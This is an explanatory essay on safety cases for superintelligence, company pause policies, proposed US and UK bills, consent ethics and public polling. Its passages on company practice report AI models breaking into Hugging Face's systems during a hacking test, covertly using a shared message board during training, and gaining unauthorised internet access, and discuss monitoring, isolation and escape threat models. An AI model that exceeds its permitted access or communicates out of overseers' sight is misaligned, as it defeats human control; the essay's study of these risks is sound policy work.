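Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg noticed a problem with safety arguments of this kind and described it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the argument is sound*. If the argument contains a mistake, we need another estimate. The full calculation is

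P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, the answer is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's estimate of one in a billion. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument contains a mistake.

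Experts do make such mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, American designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added so much that the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

The correction makes a large difference for superintelligence because the risk if the developer's argument is flawed isn't small. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is 10 per cent. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, but its argument has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case we use the researchers' 10 per cent. The total risk is then about 0.5 per cent, or 50 times what the developer claimed. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total, while halving the claimed risk would barely change it. Regulators should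 therefore spend more time on how the argument could be wrong than on the developer's final number.

One remedy is to offer several arguments that don't share weaknesses. For the collider, physicists could appeal both to theory, which predicts that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, and to the survival of old stars. AI developers also use several safeguards, but these may not fail independently. If three safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail one time in a thousand. If any system that can defeat one can also defeat the others, all three will fail one time in ten.

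### How to build a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. They then look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They answer each defeater or change the system.

For superintelligence, the main claim might be that training and running the system carries an acceptably low risk of catastrophe. A developer could support it in three ways:

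- **The system can't cause a catastrophe.** Skilled testers have tried to get dangerous behaviour out of it and failed.
- **People could stop it.** Even if the system tried to cause harm, isolation and monitoring would prevent it.
- **The system wouldn't try.** It is aligned, and will remain so in situations that nobody has tested.

A true superintelligence would make the first claim false almost by definition. The second becomes harder to defend as the system becomes more capable than the people who designed its confinement. The safety case therefore depends mostly on alignment, where the evidence is poor. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on isolating its models. That may be sensible for today's systems, but a safety case for superintelligence would need to rely increasingly on alignment, the part OpenAI trusts least.

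A document can also look convincing when nobody understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and AI systems can now write the documents. They propose that developers write down why their understanding is good enough, and answer four questions about the safety argument:

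- Does it hold together logically?
- Do facts and evidence support it?
- Are its simplifications close enough to the truth for this decision? An example might be the assumption that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.
- Does it agree with what other informed people think, and if not, why not? A developer claiming a one-in-a-million risk would have to explain why so many AI researchers are wrong.

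The person who makes the decision would also have to show that they understand the argument themselves, by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. They would list what they don't understand, which would be a long list for superintelligence, and say whether it matters. Nobody can predict a superintelligence's strategies in detail, so any prediction would have to be about its goals or its limits. Barrett and colleagues suggest that discovering we can't understand a very advanced system may itself be useful. It could, for instance, be a good reason not to switch the system on.

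They tried their method on an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write the code for robots working alongside people, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. The method could be applied to both, and in the robotics case it led the team to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them on anyone, so we don't yet know whether a busy chief executive could pass by memorizing the right answers.

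### What companies do now

Many AI companies have policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company can protect against them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For models that reach the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The people who judge these safeguards all belong to the organization that wants to proceed. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

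In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI only then discovered that models in training had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

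A month later, another model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These pauses show that OpenAI will accept disruptive delays after something goes wrong. A good safety case should reveal such weaknesses before they lead to an incident.

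OpenAI now seems to agree. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan would be far better than present practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts it would be enough.

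OpenAI has also let in outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that four groups would examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

- Training hasn't rewarded models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it in use inside the company.
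- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. He welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These are reasonable terms for an audit, but Apollo has no power to stop a training run.

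Anthropic's most recent commitments came with Amodei's November essay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and would delay it further if security and alignment hadn't improved enough. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making the next generation more capable. Security and safety researchers can use the model during that time if the company has found it safe for internal use. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the delay, so the delay is closer than OpenAI's pauses to showing that a system is safe before going ahead. But Anthropic itself decides how much improvement is enough.

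### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants American law to require much of this from every company near the frontier. His proposals are:

- **Risk assessments** before a company starts training a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, with public reports of serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits** by the government or by groups it has approved, with power to block a model whose risks are unacceptable.
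- **Independent evaluators** inside companies, with access similar to that of employees.
- **A waiting period** of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successor. A regulator could extend it.
- **Safety standards that rise with capability**, with power to stop training or deployment if a company doesn't meet them.

Most importantly, the rules would apply before training and internal use. If a system could escape or take over while its developers were still testing it, a review just before public release would come too late. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

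The fifth principle needs a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

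### Too weak, too strong or not sincere

Several critics think Amodei's rules would allow far too much. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more basically, that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so a regulator who approves models one by one would give companies an official endorsement while the danger continued.

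Westover and Sheffield are right that a test can't certify what testers don't know how to measure. Testing is still useful, as when OpenAI's own tests led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But a failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. A law could therefore let regulators treat a pass as necessary for going ahead, but never as sufficient.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that companies would follow only the letter of the rules. He supports independent audits of risk reports but can't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its real decisions. He also objects that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. That complaint is fair, because this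 is the main claim a safety case would have to establish.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. A draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers leaked in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if officials could point to a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and only a federal judge could have ordered the halt. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's new proposals but wants to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies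 for, so the company could answer him by supporting a bill that contains them.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and new competitors can't. It also recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. That false alarm is a good reason to ask for specific evidence, which a safety case would supply, but it doesn't show that later alarms are false, especially now that models have broken into other companies' systems.

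The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that US Representative Ted Lieu wanted Amodei to certify that Anthropic could switch off its models and agents, now and in later years. A developer can demonstrate this for a model running in its own data centre. Nobody could yet honestly certify it for a superintelligence, so if regulators required it, developers would have to wait.

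### Giving government the power to say no

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | A regulator, with few detailed rules | No binding federal safety standards |
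| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | Approval concerns release, but danger may begin earlier |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The bills differ from Anthropic's leaked draft in who bears the burden of proof. Under that draft, the government would have had to convince a judge that a serious danger was near. Under a licensing system, the developer has to satisfy the regulator first. For an ordinary product, good evidence may make this difference unimportant. For superintelligence, neither side is likely to have conclusive evidence, so development will usually go ahead if the government bears the burden and have to wait if developers bear it.

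None of the three bills is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Tam, in *United States*, reported that states have moved faster. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. With the 18-month delay that is normal for a complicated law, a federal bill passed in early 2027 would take full effect after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

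### Safe, but is it wanted?

Almost all these procedures ask whether a system might cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. If a developer could prove that its system obeys the law, resists misuse and always accepts being switched off, the system should pass every review. Companies and governments might then hand it one job after another until people had little influence left, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. No single release would cause this, so reviewers could correctly find each one safe without ever considering the combined effect.

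A safety case could address what a world full of models like the developer's would be like, but only if someone included that question. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to explain why they have framed a decision in one way rather than another. Under that requirement, a company that asks only whether its next model is safe to release would have to explain why it hasn't asked the broader question. It could reasonably reply that its engineers have no special authority to say which future people should want.

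Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, come closer than most developers to answering this question. According to InfoCom, they argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it became far more capable than they can understand. They therefore propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities develop. They think society should decide how far superintelligence should go. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

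## Who has the right to decide, and how could the public be asked?

Altman and Brockman say society should decide how far superintelligence goes. That would require working out whose agreement counts and how to get it. Developers are already taking risks on behalf of people they have never asked.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine being in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would of course refuse.

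Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and Altman had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk, while the driver at least asks the passengers.

The example is less useful for isolating the importance of consent, because the risk of the jump far outweighs the benefit. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent chance of death takes away 146 days of life on average, and the jump saves only five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and will probably die if the taxi waits. The driver now has a serious reason to jump, but should still ask the others. People who hope superintelligence will cure diseases think our situation is more like this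 second case.

Häggström also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest probability of extinction at which someone would still want AI development to continue. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because advanced AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A Faust parameter is also personal. Aaronson can accept a 2 per cent risk of his own death, but that doesn't entitle him to impose it on a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

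### Whose agreement would be enough?

In medicine, a doctor needs the patient's informed consent, and any patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for a whole society. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. If even one person in a million objected to superintelligence, 8,000 people would veto it. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that without a veto, people can't opt out, so it's misleading to say they have given informed consent.

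Häggström concludes that developers need collective democratic consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

Majority rule is the normal way to settle disagreements in a democracy, but it's less convincing for an irreversible gamble. People who lose an ordinary election have good reason to accept the result because they may win the next one. If the decision could end in extinction or permanent machine rule, there may be no next election. It would therefore be reasonable to require more than a simple majority, as many countries do for constitutional changes.

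Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote couldn't provide consent for everyone else. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed a statement against superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. For example, a catastrophe could kill both a farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in California, though only the shareholder had any prospect of profit.

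We let people impose some risks on others without asking them. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and this seems fair because nearly everyone benefits from roads, drivers have to follow rules, and their insurers pay for the damage. A developer could try to meet a similar standard by sharing the benefits of superintelligence worldwide. But nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, so even generous sharing would justify only a very small risk.

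Another possibility is hypothetical consent, which means asking what people *would* agree to. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because almost anyone would want to be saved. But we can ask people now alive what they want, and they disagree. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all, even a weak one.

We can have only hypothetical consent from future people, and it doesn't tell us much. We can be confident that nobody would agree to a life of constant agony, but it's much harder to know whether people born in 2200 would agree to a world run by machines, especially since our choice will affect who is born. Present voters can protect future people more reliably by refusing to make any arrangement permanent than by guessing how they would have voted.

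### People who die waiting

Delay may also lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it, if superintelligence would have saved them. If building superintelligence requires everyone's consent, perhaps delaying it does too. Nobody could get everyone's consent for either, so requiring it can't settle whether to build or delay.

The two cases differ, however, in who bears the risk. A dying patient may have a right to try an unproven drug because the patient takes the risk, but nobody has a right to a drug that might also kill other people. By the same reasoning, an 85-year-old can ask others to accept some danger for the sake of a cure, but can't insist on it.

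This is a good answer to a company that builds superintelligence without asking anyone. It gives less support to a ban, because a government that forbids a rescue is actively preventing it. If most people wanted to take the risk and their government stopped them, those who died waiting would have a serious complaint. Old and seriously ill people therefore need a proper say, and an online poll could easily miss them if its volunteers are mostly healthy.

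### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who rarely agree, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

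The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. That is fair if someone can tell when the conditions hold, but otherwise the prohibition would in practice be permanent.

The Statement doesn't define scientific consensus, and counting how many experts see no risk would be a poor way to measure it. If 95 per cent see no risk and 5 per cent see a 50 per cent chance of extinction, the average estimate is 2.5 per cent, which is more than Aaronson would accept. A better test would be to ask a fixed panel for probabilities and require that hardly anyone on it puts the risk above a stated limit. The United Nations already backs an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence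 race* (Aguirre, 2026). Any such panel would have to judge a particular developer's plan, because we can infer little about one company's design from the safety of another's.

To measure public buy-in, someone would have to choose a threshold, a list of countries and a date. Opinion can shift after a frightening incident or a new cure, so a majority should probably have to last for a year or two. Voters can't sensibly accept a risk until scientists can tell them roughly how large it is, so the public should give its final answer after the experts have given theirs.

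The second condition adds to the first, since people could be convinced that superintelligence was safe and still reject it because they didn't want to live in a world where machines did everything important.

### Two attempts at a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. Unlike the bills on testing and approval, it would ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such systems, or release any that weren't already public. Individuals could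 face up to 20 years in prison.

What a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this may cover models already on sale. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, is narrower and applies to AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

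In early November both versions were still in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to start again. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Democrats to make the ban a priority from the first day. Trump opposes international controls and told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

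The British bill came two weeks earlier, on 8 September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it under a rule that gives backbenchers a few minutes to propose a law, and the campaign group ControlAI had drafted it. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities. It would ban such systems, restrict the steps leading to them, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The definition wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot, but officials applying it would have to judge whether an unfinished system could overpower them.

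More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. The bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

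Sobel's bill may still have helped put the subject on the agenda. The Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber of the House of Commons on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Eleven days later, Burnham told MPs that controlling AI would be the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

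### The same public, different answers

Supporters of a ban often say that the public is on their side. Polls give this claim some support, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked.

| American poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Adults | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% agree |
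| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
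| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Pause more advanced models or continue developing them | 48% pause, 31% continue |

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found majority support in every political group, from 63 per cent of Republicans to 72 per cent of Democrats, Common Dreams reported. With a sample that size, chance alone would usually move the total by less than three percentage points. The bigger problem is that the question combined two policies, so someone who wanted a short pause but no permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

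Public First's poll for Politico covered six countries. Its American figures, which Common Dreams also reported, show much weaker support for a pause, probably partly because people could choose continued development as a positive alternative, and about a fifth chose neither. A pause with a new safety regulator is also easier to support than a pause alone.

The AI Policy Institute's results are the clearest evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, two questions described the ban in the same words, but support for it rose from 21 to 63 per cent when the alternative changed from safety standards to no rules. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment rather than a ban or no regulation. This conclusion also depends partly on how the institute set up the choice,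 because its preferred option was the middle one and people often avoid extremes. A nine-country survey described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* also found more demand for rules than for bans.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 5 per cent of Americans supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, claimed on this basis that 95 per cent don't want a race to superintelligence. But a person can want more regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

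Questions about danger vary just as much. Politico found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, but this includes everyone who rated the risk from "moderate" to "certain". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed said AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of the sample listed AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list it.

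That is odd if people mean what they say. Perhaps they feel they can't do anything, or have never thought about the question beyond answering it. Either way, these polls are good evidence that Americans don't want companies to regulate themselves, but weak evidence that they have made up their minds about superintelligence.

### Polls, votes and assemblies

Other methods give people more time or more power. None gives them both.

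| Method | How it works | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample answers questions in a few minutes | What people think now | Answers depend on wording |
| Referendum | Every citizen can vote | What one country will do | A complicated choice becomes yes or no |
| Citizens' assembly | Around 100 people chosen by lot hear evidence and write recommendations | Which policies a varied group can agree on | Few people take part |
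| Deliberative poll | A random sample answers questions before and after discussion with experts and one another | How informed discussion changes opinion | The organizers choose the briefing |

A referendum can stop a technology even at the last moment. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on the country's first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf. The noes won by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the station never opened. But a national vote couldn't protect Austria from other countries' choices. Eight years later, fallout from the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine reached Austria.

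Ireland used a citizens' assembly and then a referendum to decide whether to change its abortion law. The assembly of 99 people chosen at random spent several weekends hearing doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended changing the law. In 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had helped to define the question, and the public vote gave the decision authority. The same sequence could work for superintelligence within one country, although Irish voters can reverse their decision and people living under a superintelligence might not be able to.

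The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, runs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2025 the lab held a deliberation on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, regularly asks people in dozens of countries about their hopes and fears for AI through its Global Dialogues. These projects show that ordinary people can discuss AI in some depth, and that organizers can reach beyond the countries that build it. But neither project was meant to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Even if people agree on when an agent should ask before spending their money, they haven't consented to the creation of a successor that could outthink every government.

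### Should voters decide at all?

The public could decide whether superintelligence is worth the risk, even though many people have probably given it very little thought and few could follow a technical paper on alignment. Patients make a similar decision about surgery without being surgeons, after a surgeon tells them the odds.

A deliberative poll could divide the work in the same way, by asking people for their Faust parameters, the highest risk of extinction they would accept in return for, say, a world without most diseases. Suppose the median answer after discussion is 0.1 per cent, while members of a scientific panel put the risk at anything from 1 to 20 per cent. Most of the public would then reject building superintelligence whichever estimate is right, and no citizen would have had to make a forecast. The method would work less well for judging strange futures, because a weekend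 of discussion can't show people what it's like to be an uploaded mind.

Leaving every decision to experts would avoid some public mistakes, but knowing how neural networks learn doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should face. Many of the best-informed experts also work for companies that want to continue developing AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought that policy debates should give 57 per cent of their attention to science and 42 per cent to the public's values, so they favoured listening to scientists without excluding everyone else.

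The Statement on Superintelligence gives scientists and the public a veto each, so neither can approve a project alone. This guards against both a reckless public and overconfident experts. It also makes approval harder, and if superintelligence would be safe, sick people would wait longer for any treatments it could provide.

Rivalry between countries is a more serious difficulty, because if American voters refuse, China's government might build superintelligence without asking its people. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, proposes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and use credible threats and Western control over advanced chips to stop others from building it. This is plausible while training the best models takes enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers, but the coalition would lose much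 of its leverage if China could make equally good chips. It would also need the United States, whose president rejects international control. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but they can't enforce that alone.

Pollsters could at least ask separately about a national ban and an international one. Someone might oppose their country stopping while China carried on, but support a treaty that stopped both countries and let inspectors check. If pollsters ask only about "a ban", they can't distinguish that person from someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible, which a government negotiating a treaty would need to do.
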